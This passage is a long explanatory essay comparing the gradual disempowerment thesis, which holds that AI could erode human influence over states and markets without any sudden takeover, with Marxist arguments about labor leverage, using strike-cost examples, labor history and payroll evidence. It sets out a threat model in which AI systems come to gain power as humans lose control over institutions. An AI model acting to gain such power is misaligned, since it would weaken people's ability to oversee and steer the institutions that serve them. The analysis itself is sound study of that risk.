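# Gradual disempowerment and the critique of capitalism: whether one extends or displaces the other

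## The two arguments and the question between them

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden seizure of power. A January 2025 paper in AI risk research introduced the idea. Its central premise, the dependence claim, is that states and markets serve people largely because they need people's labor, taxes, military service and cooperation. If AI can supply these instead, much of the reason for serving people disappears.

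The political left has long made a related argument, that workers have power because others lose something when they stop working. This power is called labor leverage, and a strike is the clearest example of its use. The argument belongs to anticapitalist critique, the family of Marxist and other arguments that private ownership of the means of production gives owners unjust power over those who must work for them.

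Several writers have noticed how close the two arguments are. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, observes that people can veto a political order by withdrawing their contribution to it, and that AI takes this leverage away. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, quotes the view that the balance of power in a democracy depends on the leverage the average person has from creating economic value. In the socialist press, Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) named the gradual disempowerment thesis among the predictions that preceded a wave of public anxiety about jobs. It called for egalitarian policies in response, while adding that AI companies need the public to believe their products can replace labor. By October 2026 the thesis had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

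The two arguments share a premise, but the relationship between them can be read in two ways. On the extension reading, gradual disempowerment takes the labor-leverage argument to its limit and applies it to more institutions. A state that replaces its clerks and soldiers with machines stops depending on them, as mill owners stopped depending on weavers. On the displacement reading, gradual disempowerment replaces conflict between classes with conflict between humans and machines, and draws attention away from the people who own the machines. A union organizer and an AI safety researcher might agree that labor leverage is ending but disagree about whether to resist the owners or the machines.

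### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small, ordinary improvements in AI could lead to a permanent loss of human control, even if no powerful system abruptly takes over, which is the scenario AI safety researchers discuss most. A version of the paper appeared later that year at a leading machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six core claims.

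1. Societal systems such as governments and economies respond to what people do and in turn shape the common future. At present they broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned with human preferences: deliberate human action, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labor and cognition.
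3. As that reliance shrinks, people lose some of their ability to align the systems by either route, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the next. A firm with economic power can influence regulation, for instance, and use the new rules to gain more economic power.
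6. If many systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable even to sustain themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

In AI research, "alignment" means the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to institutions. They use "explicit alignment" for what people do to steer institutions on purpose, such as voting or choosing what to buy. "Implicit alignment" arises without anyone intending it, because institutions depend on human labor and thought. Human employees of a tax office can object to an order, leak it, carry it out slowly or resign, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage earners healthy and employed.

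The third claim is that explicit alignment partly depends on implicit alignment. Consumers who have lost their wages have fewer purchases to withhold, and a government that can administer and police a country without its citizens has less to fear from ignoring their votes. Formal rights could therefore remain in place after losing much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see, since no society has ever been without it. For the same reason it is hard to test, and the historical evidence about states bears on it only indirectly.

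They also distinguish two degrees of loss in the economy, culture and the state. Relative disempowerment means losing one's share of influence while still living well. Absolute disempowerment means losing the means to meet basic needs. Suppose a household's income doubles while the economy grows tenfold. The household is richer, but its share of total income falls to a fifth of what it was, so its preferences count for far less in what the economy produces. Rapid growth could hide this loss for years, because nobody in the household would feel poorer. Now suppose AI-run industries bid for the same land and energy, and the price of necessities triples. The household's doubled income then buys only two-thirds of the necessities it used to buy.

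In a footnote to the first of the six claims, Kulveit and colleagues decline to judge whether present institutions are "ethical or just". This is reasonable for their purpose, because their argument needs only that institutions respond to most people's preferences, which they can do while treating some of those people unjustly. But critics of capitalism begin by judging those institutions unjust. Readers who accept all six claims could still disagree about whether to preserve the influence that people had before AI, since some would object that it was never fairly shared. The paper's reference list includes no work by Marx, but this is only weak evidence that the paper doesn't extend his critique, since authors can extend an argument without citing it.

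### Capitalism and three complaints against it

The means of production are the natural resources, tools and workplaces people use to produce goods and services. Capital is wealth that its owner uses to make more wealth. Wage labor is work that people do for pay, typically under an employer's direction and because they have little else to live on. A class is a group of people who share a position in this arrangement. Capitalists own the means of production and hire workers, who sell their ability to work.

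The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Socialism*, by Pablo Gilabert and Martin O'Neill, defines capitalism by three features. Private owners control most of the means of production, people legally own their labor power, and markets allocate most goods and investment. A division between capitalists and workers typically follows, but a society of independent producers could have all three features without it. Many socialists add that a society without wage labor is not capitalist.

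AI complicates these definitions. A program that does a clerk's work is a tool, and so part of the means of production. The employer who used to hire the clerk now owns or rents a substitute for the clerk's labor. The extension reading depends on seeing AI this way, while the displacement reading treats AI systems as closer to rival participants that could gain power themselves. If machines did all the work, it would also be harder to say whether the economy was still capitalist, because private property and markets might remain after wage labor had disappeared.

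Critics of capitalism make several complaints, three of which matter for the comparison. (The encyclopedia entry also discusses inefficiency and alienation, meaning work that stunts the worker.) One of the three is exploitation. In the technical Marxist sense, capitalists exploit workers when the goods workers can buy with their wages embody less value than the goods they make. If value is measured in hours of labor, a worker might spend eight hours making goods and receive a wage that buys only five hours' worth of goods. The employer keeps the other three hours' worth.

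This describes a transfer without showing that it is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a transfer from workers to people who cannot work has the same form, and few would condemn it. Some philosophers therefore locate the wrong in compulsion, since workers without property face severe poverty if they refuse the work. John Roemer located it in the unequal ownership of productive assets before the bargain is made. Nicholas Vrousalis locates it in domination, where one party uses power over another to enrich itself. When applied to employment, all of these accounts assume that the employer gains from the worker's effort. If employers no longer need that effort, they have nothing left to exploit, but the workers may be no better off.

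Domination by owners is a separate complaint, because a person can be subject to another's will even when the pay is fair. According to the encyclopedia entry, workers without means of production must largely accept the terms on offer, managers then decide what they do all day, and owners have outsized influence on the laws that govern both the terms and the work. The entry adds, following Marx, that competition drives firms to adopt labor-saving technology, which creates unemployment and weakens the individual worker's bargaining position. So the idea that machines erode workers' leverage was part of anticapitalist critique long before AI. The entry also argues that owners gain political influence from the government's dependence on them, since governments need private investment to generate tax revenue and therefore defer to capitalists. Workers and owners can both press a government that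 needs them, and AI threatens the workers' leverage first.

The third complaint is that competition compels owners as well as workers. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx argues that employers imposed hours long enough to shorten workers' lives because of competition, regardless of any employer's good or ill will. Competition confronted them as "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist". In his history of the English factory laws, he describes manufacturers who obeyed the Factory Act of 1833 and petitioned Parliament about rivals who did not, because compliance put them at a disadvantage. To treat workers decently without losing ground to competitors, they needed a law that bound every manufacturer.

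Later Marxists have made this the center of their theory. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *A Response to Critics*, defines capitalism as a system in which both producers and those who appropriate what they produce depend on the market for their survival, so both are subject to its pressures. According to Jacobin's *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (2023), the philosopher Søren Mau argues that capital has economic power over everyone, including capitalists. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, a study of readings by Mau and Michael Heinrich, distinguishes this from the "vertical" domination of workers by the capitalist class. The distinction is useful for understanding a worker-owned cooperative, whose members have no capitalist above them but must still cut their costs when a rival does, or lose customers.

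Gradual disempowerment has the least in common with the complaint about exploitation, which requires that somebody's labor be worth taking. It is closest to the complaint about compulsion by competition, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence mainly because machines become the more competitive choice for nearly every role. No firm or ministry has to want the overall result. The paper's footnote on justice does little to weaken this resemblance, because some Marxists hold that their own criticism of capitalism needs no moral foundation.

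### What would count as extending or displacing

Four questions make the difference between the readings definite enough to test.

| Question | Answer that favors extension | Answer that favors displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses power? | First those who live by their work, then others whom institutions stop needing | Humans as a whole, owners included |
| By what mechanism? | Refusal to work or cooperate stops being costly to those in power | AI systems take over decisions, whatever the relations between classes |
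| Who or what gains? | The owners of AI, or the competitive accumulation of capital that drives them | AI systems themselves |
| What would count as a solution? | A change in who owns and governs AI and its proceeds | Limits on what AI may do, and lasting human control over it |

The question about mechanism is already disputed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the sociological critic Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and he finds no opposing feedback in which people see what is happening and organize against it. He attributes this omission to treating society as a set of interacting systems, an approach that handles conflict and collective action badly.

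The objection favors the displacement reading, because struggle is central to the older argument. Marx describes the limited working day as the outcome of centuries of conflict between capitalists and laborers, and a theory without such conflict would have dropped something essential. But the omission may be a gap that Kulveit and colleagues could fill. They propose remedies, so they must think that people can still act. They can also reply that if opposition depends on leverage, it has to come while institutions still need people, because a public that waits until the harm is obvious may have little left to withhold. That reply assumes the labor-leverage argument, which supports the extension reading.

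The answers in the table may fall in different columns. Gradual disempowerment might extend the older argument's mechanism, since both arguments depend on what happens to people when others no longer need them, but displace its account of who gains. The result could also change over time if owners gained at first and later lost control of the systems they owned.

The two arguments may also be independent. A country's citizens could own its AI systems in common and vote on their use, while its ministries, army and firms replaced nearly all their staff. No private owner would exploit anyone there, but the six claims would still give citizens reason to worry about how long their votes would count. Another country could forbid employers to replace workers with AI. Its workers would keep their leverage but still hand over part of what they produce to the people who own the factories. Each country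 would have solved only one of the problems, so someone who cared about both would need two sets of remedies.

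## How workers' leverage works and what AI is doing to it

### The reserve army of labor

Marx traced workers' weak bargaining position to the unemployed and underemployed, whom he called the industrial reserve army of labor. An employer who can hire from this pool can refuse a demand for higher pay, and workers who know this are slower to ask. On Marx's account, labor-saving machines keep refilling the pool because employers buy more machines when wages rise.

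Other economists expected those people to find new jobs, a view that Marx called compensation theory. The economist Nuno Teles retraces the dispute in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026). In this theory, a labor-saving machine lowers prices, customers spend the difference on other goods, and the displaced workers find jobs making those goods or building the machines. Marx answered that machine building cannot absorb them all, since employers buy a machine only when it takes less labor to make than it replaces. If a machine replaces ten years of labor and takes six to build, at least four years of work must come from elsewhere. He accepted that new investment, public works and new kinds of consumption might supply it.

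The theory of the reserve army therefore explains workers' bargaining power more than it predicts permanent mass unemployment. As Teles reads Marx, employers have the strongest reason to mechanize when the reserve army is small and workers are hardest to replace. The army is a "reserve" because employers expect to call on its members again in the next boom.

Some employers have bought machines mainly to weaken their workers. Dillow (2026), in *Marx on AI*, cites the political theorist Langdon Winner on expensive machinery meant to break unions. Winner's example was Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago in the 1880s, where new molding machines made worse castings at a higher cost than skilled molders had. McCormick gave up the machines after three years, but by then the molders' union was gone.

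### Structural and associational power

Writers on the left often describe workers' power in terms from the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) distinguished structural power from associational power. Structural power is the leverage workers get from their position in production or from the scarcity of their skills. Associational power comes from acting together in unions, parties, works councils and other organizations.

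In *Forces of Labor*, the sociologist Beverly Silver further divided structural power into two kinds (reviewed in Selwyn 2007, *Workers' power under global capitalism*). Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills or low unemployment. A welder in a town short of welders has it, and uses it by threatening to leave. Workplace bargaining power comes from holding a position where a small stoppage causes a large one. A crane operator at a busy port has this kind, even if many other people could learn the job.

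A new technology can make workers easier to replace while increasing the disruption they can cause by stopping work. The assembly line took away much of the craft skill that had made autoworkers hard to replace. But as Selwyn explains, each workshop in a car plant made components that other workers assembled immediately, to save time and storage. If a few dozen people stopped making one component, they could halt the whole factory, and then the suppliers' factories. Workers at General Motors used this power in the sit-down strikes of 1936 and 1937 and won recognition for their union.

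Carmakers responded by moving into Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s, and in the 1970s and 1980s into Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, where authoritarian governments and high unemployment made organizing dangerous. Silver found that after some years the new workforces were striking about as much as American autoworkers had when the companies began to leave. Real industrial wages in São Paulo rose by an average of 10 percent a year from 1985 to 1989, while unemployment also rose. Silver counted labor unrest from reports in *The Times* of London and *The New York Times*, which is a reasonable way to follow long trends but will have missed many local disputes.

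Her finding is less reassuring about AI. Conflict followed the car companies because they needed workers wherever they went. A company that moves a task from its staff to software does not hire a similar number of workers elsewhere, although people still have to build and maintain the data centers.

Wright himself focused on associational power, and he argued that it does not always hurt employers. He drew the relationship as a reversed letter J. Employers do best when workers have no organization, and worse as unions gain strength. Beyond some threshold they do better again, because strong unions can bargain over training, help raise productivity and persuade their members to accept new technology in return for job security. This recovery depends on the value of workers' cooperation. If AI makes that cooperation less valuable, employers lose a reason to tolerate strong unions, even in countries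 where they have been comfortable with them for decades.

### Why coal miners could stop an economy

Coal miners had workplace power over whole countries. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, attributes this power to how coal moved. By the end of the nineteenth century, industrial regions drew great quantities of energy from a few coalfields, and all the coal moved through narrow channels from the coal face to the railway, the port and the factory. The miners, railway workers and dockers at the junctions could cut off the supply. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at about three times the average rate for major industries.

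Mining also made it easier for workers to organize. Miners usually worked in pairs in separate underground chambers, where managers rarely watched them. They decided for themselves where to cut and how much to leave standing to hold up the roof. Many of their strikes were attempts to defend this independence against mechanization, longer hours or more dangerous methods.

Governments and owners took the threat seriously. After a wave of German coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and supported labor reforms. In the United States, the Rockefeller family hired the Canadian labor expert Mackenzie King after the 1914 massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado. King warned that a shutdown of mines and railways would paralyze a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. Mitchell argues that such fears helped push industrialists and their political allies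 to accept welfare programs and universal suffrage, though he acknowledges that the strikes often failed. In his 2011 book of the same name, he adds that earlier generations of workers had demands but no effective way of forcing powerful people to listen.

Oil gave workers fewer opportunities of this kind. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so fewer workers are needed to produce the same amount of energy, and they work above ground where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railway crews did for coal. Oil is also light and fluid enough to ship cheaply across oceans, so if a strike closed one oilfield, a company could send its tankers to another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, in which everything passes through one trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid, in which the flow can take another path. After the Second World War,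 American planners helped convert Western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

Oil workers did find choke points, but even those whose labor was essential could not always keep withholding it. In Iraq in 1948, strikers closed a pumping station called K3, which supplied the gasoline for other pumping stations, and kept it closed for two weeks. The company surrounded the strikers with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. They then set out to march the 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah.

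AI services are probably more like oil than coal in this respect. A company that runs the same model in several data centers can move work to the others if the staff at one walk out. Advanced chip factories may be more like coal, because there are few of them.

To have the kind of leverage the miners had, workers must be needed, be able to refuse work, and act together. Structural power comes mostly from being needed, and associational power from acting together. The ability to refuse gets less attention in these theories, perhaps because writers on modern wage labor, unlike historians of slavery and serfdom, can usually take some of it for granted.

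### Being needed without being free

Being needed does not always improve workers' position. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, revived an older hypothesis that scarce labor can worsen it. Where land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so a landowner who wants to hire them must offer about as much as they could earn alone.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land and would grow the same amount on an estate. To stop them from leaving, the landowner has to let them keep about 100 sacks, and so gains nothing. If the law forbids the family to leave, the landowner can take 40 of the 100 sacks. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working can exist together, but not all three.

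His main case was Russia. From the late fifteenth century the Russian state fought long wars that taxes could not pay for, so it gave its soldiers land and expected peasants to support them. Those peasants had empty land to move to, and over the next two centuries the state took away their right to leave, partly because their labor was so badly needed.

The Black Death is an awkward case for the hypothesis. The plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century and made labor scarce almost everywhere, but serfdom declined in some societies and intensified in others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) can produce either result. When labor is scarce, each worker's output is worth more, so an employer gains more by forcing extra effort out of them. But scarcity can also improve workers' outside options (what they could get elsewhere),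 which makes coercing them less profitable. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Evidence from one serf society favors Domar. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, examined 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that scarcer labor, relative to land, went with more coercion overall. The effect weakened as land became more abundant. Because all these villages were already under serfdom, the comparison is better evidence of how hard lords pressed their serfs than of why serfdom arose in some countries and not in others.

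The more someone needs other people's work, the more reason they have to secure it, whether with better pay or with force. Which option serves them better depends largely on whether workers can leave or stop working. Enslaved people and serfs had some leverage, since they could run away, work slowly or revolt, but their owners' need for labor also made overseers and patrols worth paying for. States that depend on their citizens can likewise respond with better treatment or with force.

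AI could reduce wage workers' leverage even while employers still need every one of them. Economists explain part of many wages as an efficiency wage, a premium that employers pay because they cannot watch everyone. A worker who earns more than the going rate has something to lose by slacking. According to Wright, employers can spend money on this premium or on better monitoring. If software makes monitoring cheap, they can cut the premium and still get the same effort.

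In Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely cites Amazon workers' allegation that the company used algorithmic management to watch them and stifle union organizing. Seema Patel, who teaches law at Stanford, said that AI lets employers discipline hundreds of thousands of workers in ways that no group of human managers could. If the allegation is right, the software weakens workers' ability to act together as well as their ability to slow down their work, even before robots take over the packing.

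### What a strike costs an employer

A simple example shows how to measure the loss of leverage. A firm takes in 10,000 a day before wages and pays 6,000 in wages, which leaves a profit of 4,000. During a strike it produces nothing and pays no wages, so the strike costs it 4,000 a day in lost profit.

Now suppose AI can maintain 40 percent of output during a strike, at a cost of 1,000 a day. The firm takes in 4,000, pays 1,000 for the AI and makes a profit of 3,000. The strike costs it only 1,000 a day. The workers' leverage has fallen by three quarters, although the firm has not replaced anyone and the workers still give up 6,000 a day in wages.

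The change affects what the workers can win. A 10 percent raise would cost this firm 600 a day. A 30-day strike costs it 120,000 without AI, as much as paying the raise for 200 days, but 30,000 with AI, as much as paying it for 50. An employer who would once have settled might now wait out the strike.

In general, a strike's daily cost to the firm is its normal profit minus the profit it can still make with AI. In this firm, the cost reaches zero when AI can keep up 50 percent of output, because takings of 5,000 less the 1,000 for AI equal the usual profit of 4,000. Half the usual output is enough because the firm pays no wages during a strike.

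One objection is that a firm that can get 40 percent of its output for 1,000 a day should do so all the time, since the workers who now produce it cost 2,400. (The table assumes that the firm began with 100 workers, each paid 60 a day and contributing equally.) The firm might hold back because a contract forbids the change, because managers have not yet reorganized the work, or because customers would accept the AI's output for a few weeks but not for years. Otherwise it will replace some of its staff, and the leverage of those who remain will change again.

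| Situation | Profit on a normal day | Profit during a strike | Daily cost of the strike | Cost per striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, no AI | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 100 workers, AI ready to do 40% of the work | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 60 workers, AI already doing 40% of the work | 5,400 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 40 |
| 60 workers, and the AI cannot run without them | 5,400 | 0 | 5,400 | 90 |

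Each worker has the least leverage when AI can do part of the work but is not yet doing it. Once the firm has replaced 40 of its 100 workers, the other 60 each regain their old leverage, as long as AI cannot do their jobs too and the firm cannot rehire the people it dismissed. If the AI stops whenever they stop, they have more leverage than before, as the workers in a car plant's component shop did. None of this helps the 40 who lost their jobs, and if the AI improves, the remaining workers lose leverage again in the same way.

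The figures are invented, and a real strike involves more than a day's profit, since firms sell from stock, lose customers to rivals and worry about their reputations. Still, an essay in the Australian magazine Overland describes AI in nearly the same terms as the table's second row, as a "standing reserve army of would-be scabs" that disciplines workers without necessarily replacing them. Employers don't have to pay AI wages while they hold it in reserve.

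A union can try to regain the lost leverage through bargaining. American video game performers struck for about eleven months in 2024 and 2025, largely over the use of AI to copy their voices and movements. Their new contract requires consent for such copies and lets performers suspend it during a strike, so that studios cannot use their replicas to produce new material. In the terms of the example, the employer loses the standby AI when it would matter most. The performers had an advantage because the AI was copying identifiable people whose consent the law already recognized in some form. Few other workers have a comparable claim; an accountant, for example, has none over a program that does accounts.

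### Evidence from the labor market

The most detailed evidence on whether employers still need the workers most exposed to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They then sorted occupations into five equal groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

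They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in the most exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones, so the shortfall is 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

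Nearly all of the difference comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already in these jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks for them, while employment has been flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

This pattern affects workers' leverage in ways that don't show up in the totals. People a firm never hires cannot strike against it, and they do not join its union. Workers who have jobs see fewer openings elsewhere, which makes a threat to quit less convincing. But so far, firms seem to need experienced workers, who train others and know how things are done, as much as before.

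Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that AI caused the gap. When they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the relative decline in the most exposed group shrinks from 18 percent to 9 percent and is only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It is also possible that AI does best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

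Timing is another difficulty, because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back. About 13 of the roughly 30 percentage points of relative decline since mid-2020 only undid the earlier rise. The rest came after these occupations had returned to their old position in late 2022, and is harder to explain as a return to normal.

The evidence closest to a finding of no effect comes from the American Community Survey, a government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. In the payroll sample, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points. That sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the national effect could be much smaller than the headline figure. But the survey comparison ends in 2024, and the gap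 in the payroll data has widened since.

Researchers also disagree about how far remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners when nobody will be in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as the payroll records allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The results may differ because the teams used different data, or because one measured seniority by job role and the other by age.

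Company announcements don't help much in determining why jobs were cut. When Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, early reports connected the cuts with AI, but Amazon then said the reason was its culture. Jacobin's *The Robots Are on the March, Handing Out Pink Slips* (2025) disputed this explanation. Employers may want to exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or deny it to avoid alarming staff.

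Firms like those in the payroll sample seem to have become less willing to hire young people for exposed jobs, and AI is a likely but unproved part of the reason. None of these studies measures bargaining power. In the strike example, workers lost three quarters of their leverage while the firm's payroll stayed the same.

### Lower wages or no workers

Socialists disagree about where this is heading, and two articles that Jacobin published about a month apart in 2026 represent the main positions.

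Teles, writing in August, rejects forecasts of a jobs apocalypse. People made similar predictions about computers in the 1990s and robots in the 2010s, when an Oxford study estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of computerization. Unemployment was high in both periods, but he attributes it to recessions, financial instability and austerity, and argues that blaming machines made it look natural rather than political. He thinks AI may now be creating more jobs than it destroys, through the construction of data centers and the power and water supplies they need. He also suspects AI companies of promoting forecasts of mass job losses to attract investors.

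Teles expects deskilling and lower wages. He follows Harry Braverman, whose 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* argued that managers use technology to separate the planning of work from its execution, so that less skilled, lower-paid people can carry it out. The employer still needs someone to do the job but can easily replace any particular worker, so workers lose what Silver calls marketplace power. Whether they also lose workplace power depends on how the employer arranges the work, as the autoworkers found. Teles does not want the left to oppose the technology itself, which he believes could, under public control, relieve people of drudgery.

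Lovely, writing in October, agrees that AI is a means of disciplining workers and argues that disciplining them has always been a step toward replacing them. His article begins with Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. Babbage wanted employers to break work into standard, measurable tasks and to watch the people who did them. Lovely treats this as preparation for automating the work entirely, since a task has to be standardized before a machine can do it. He draws on *Origin Stories*, in which the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker connects Babbage's calculating engines with his theories of labor control and traces similar methods to slave plantations.

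His evidence that employers want to end their dependence on workers is fairly strong. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers, over 40 percent planned to reduce their workforce by 2030 because of automation. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book from which Lovely adapted his article, describes this goal as an attempt to free capital from one of its last constraints, its dependence on human workers.

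Lovely admits that it is hard to say definitively whether those who want to replace workers are able to. His article appeared with a caption stating that employment of young workers in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent in just over a year. That figure came from an earlier version of the Stanford study. It measured the decline relative to less exposed jobs, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms, and the actual number of young people in exposed jobs fell by less.

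So far the payroll evidence fits neither forecast well. Teles is right that there has been no general loss of jobs. But he expects the damage to appear in wages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap in base pay between more and less exposed occupations has changed little, for both young and older workers. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, and employers are often slow to cut pay, so his prediction could still come true. In *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, Lichtenberg (July 2026) reported new research that supports Teles, finding that AI is cutting wages but not wiping out jobs. The payroll study is still hard to dismiss on base pay, because it uses employers' records of individual workers' earnings.

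The evidence also gives little support to socialists who describe mass displacement as already under way. The people who have lost most so far were never hired. *AI Replacement Theory* (2026), a statement from the Democratic Socialists of America group Reform and Revolution, instead describes workers replaced by AI as joining a growing unemployed population. People who were never hired may still add to the reserve army of labour, and they compete for the less exposed jobs still open to them.

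Lovely and Teles disagree more about how long employers will keep needing people than about what is happening now. The review of Lovely's book opens with a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to every hard problem by asking why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He still has his job, but he feels that anyone could take his place. Teles would call this deskilling, and Lovely would call it an early stage of replacement. Both descriptions fit because, as the strike example shows, an employer can threaten workers with a machine that does part of their job long before using it to replace them.

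Their forecasts lead to different advice. If Teles is right, employers will still need many workers, though cheaper ones, and workers who lose marketplace power can make up for it by organizing, as Brazilian autoworkers did. Solidarity's *AI demands a class struggle response* takes this view and urges socialists to support the fights workers have already begun over AI at work. If Lovely is right, workers have limited time to organize, because a union that spends ten years building its membership in an occupation may find that employers no longer mind if its members strike.

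## Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Governments, like employers, lose something when people stop cooperating, because they tax people's wages and rely on people as soldiers, clerks and police officers. If governments treat people well largely because of this need, as the dependence claim holds, then what is happening to unions whose strikes no longer hurt anyone could later happen to citizens.

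### The two arguments side by side

Each argument has five premises and a conclusion, and they match closely.

| | Dependence claim | Labor-leverage argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States, markets and cultures run on what people supply, including labor, taxes, military service and spending. | Employers need workers' labor. |
| 2 | People can withhold these things, supply them badly, or threaten those in charge. | Workers can strike, slow down or quit. |
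| 3 | Institutions therefore do better by serving people than by neglecting them. | Employers therefore make concessions. |
| 4 | Formal rights, such as the vote, keep much of their force because institutions still need people. | Labor laws and contracts keep much of their force because workers could fight for them again. |
| 5 | AI can come to supply what people supply now. | Machines and unemployed workers can replace those who refuse. |
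| Conclusion | Institutions will serve people less well unless something else makes them do so. | Pay and conditions will get worse unless workers find another source of power. |

The two arguments differ mainly in how much they depend on premise 2. The labor-leverage argument needs it, because an employer has little reason to make concessions to workers who can't refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues often mention refusal, but some of their examples don't depend on it. They suggest that states invested in schools partly because they needed educated workers to compete economically. A government could build schools for that reason even if nobody had demanded them.

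Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on profits. A school program costs 4 a year and raises wages by 10 percent, which brings in another 6 in taxes, so it pays for itself. Then AI takes over much of the work, and the government collects 20 from wages and 80 from profits. The same program now brings in 2 and still costs 4.

Taxpayers have lost leverage too. If half the wage earners refused to pay their taxes, the government would once have lost 30 and would now lose 10. This is a different kind of loss, because taxpayers who get a school by threatening to withhold their taxes are using power, whereas children who get one because it is profitable are like a horse whose owner feeds it so that it can pull a plow.

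In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why states and companies care about ordinary people. People offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of these incentives once AI can do people's work. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools.

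Drago and Laine's example of bargaining power is Silicon Valley, where companies competing for scarce programmers gave them free gourmet meals and did their laundry. Silver calls this marketplace bargaining power, and the programmers got it without a union. Drago and Laine approve of the arrangement. They share most of the premises of the labor-leverage argument but not the criticism of capitalism that usually accompanies it, because they credit capitalism and democracy with producing more value than any other systems in history.

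David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that being needed limits how badly people can be treated. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He says he would not be very scared of a machine government that still needed people in important roles, but would be much more scared of a human government that could do without him.

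Under the Khmer Rouge, between 1975 and 1979, perhaps a fifth or more of Cambodians died from execution, hunger, disease and overwork, while the regime relied on their forced labor to grow rice. That is a harsher record than Duvenaud suggests when he mentions Cambodia as perhaps the worst case but argues that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people. A government's need for people may limit how many it can lose, but even within that limit, a catastrophe is possible.

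### What the newer argument adds and leaves out

Kulveit and colleagues extend the older argument about workers to soldiers, police and officials. Soldiers and police can overthrow a government, stand aside while others do, or refuse particular orders. Officials can use discretion when they apply the law. A government that automated its army and ministries would no longer have to persuade these people or keep their families content.

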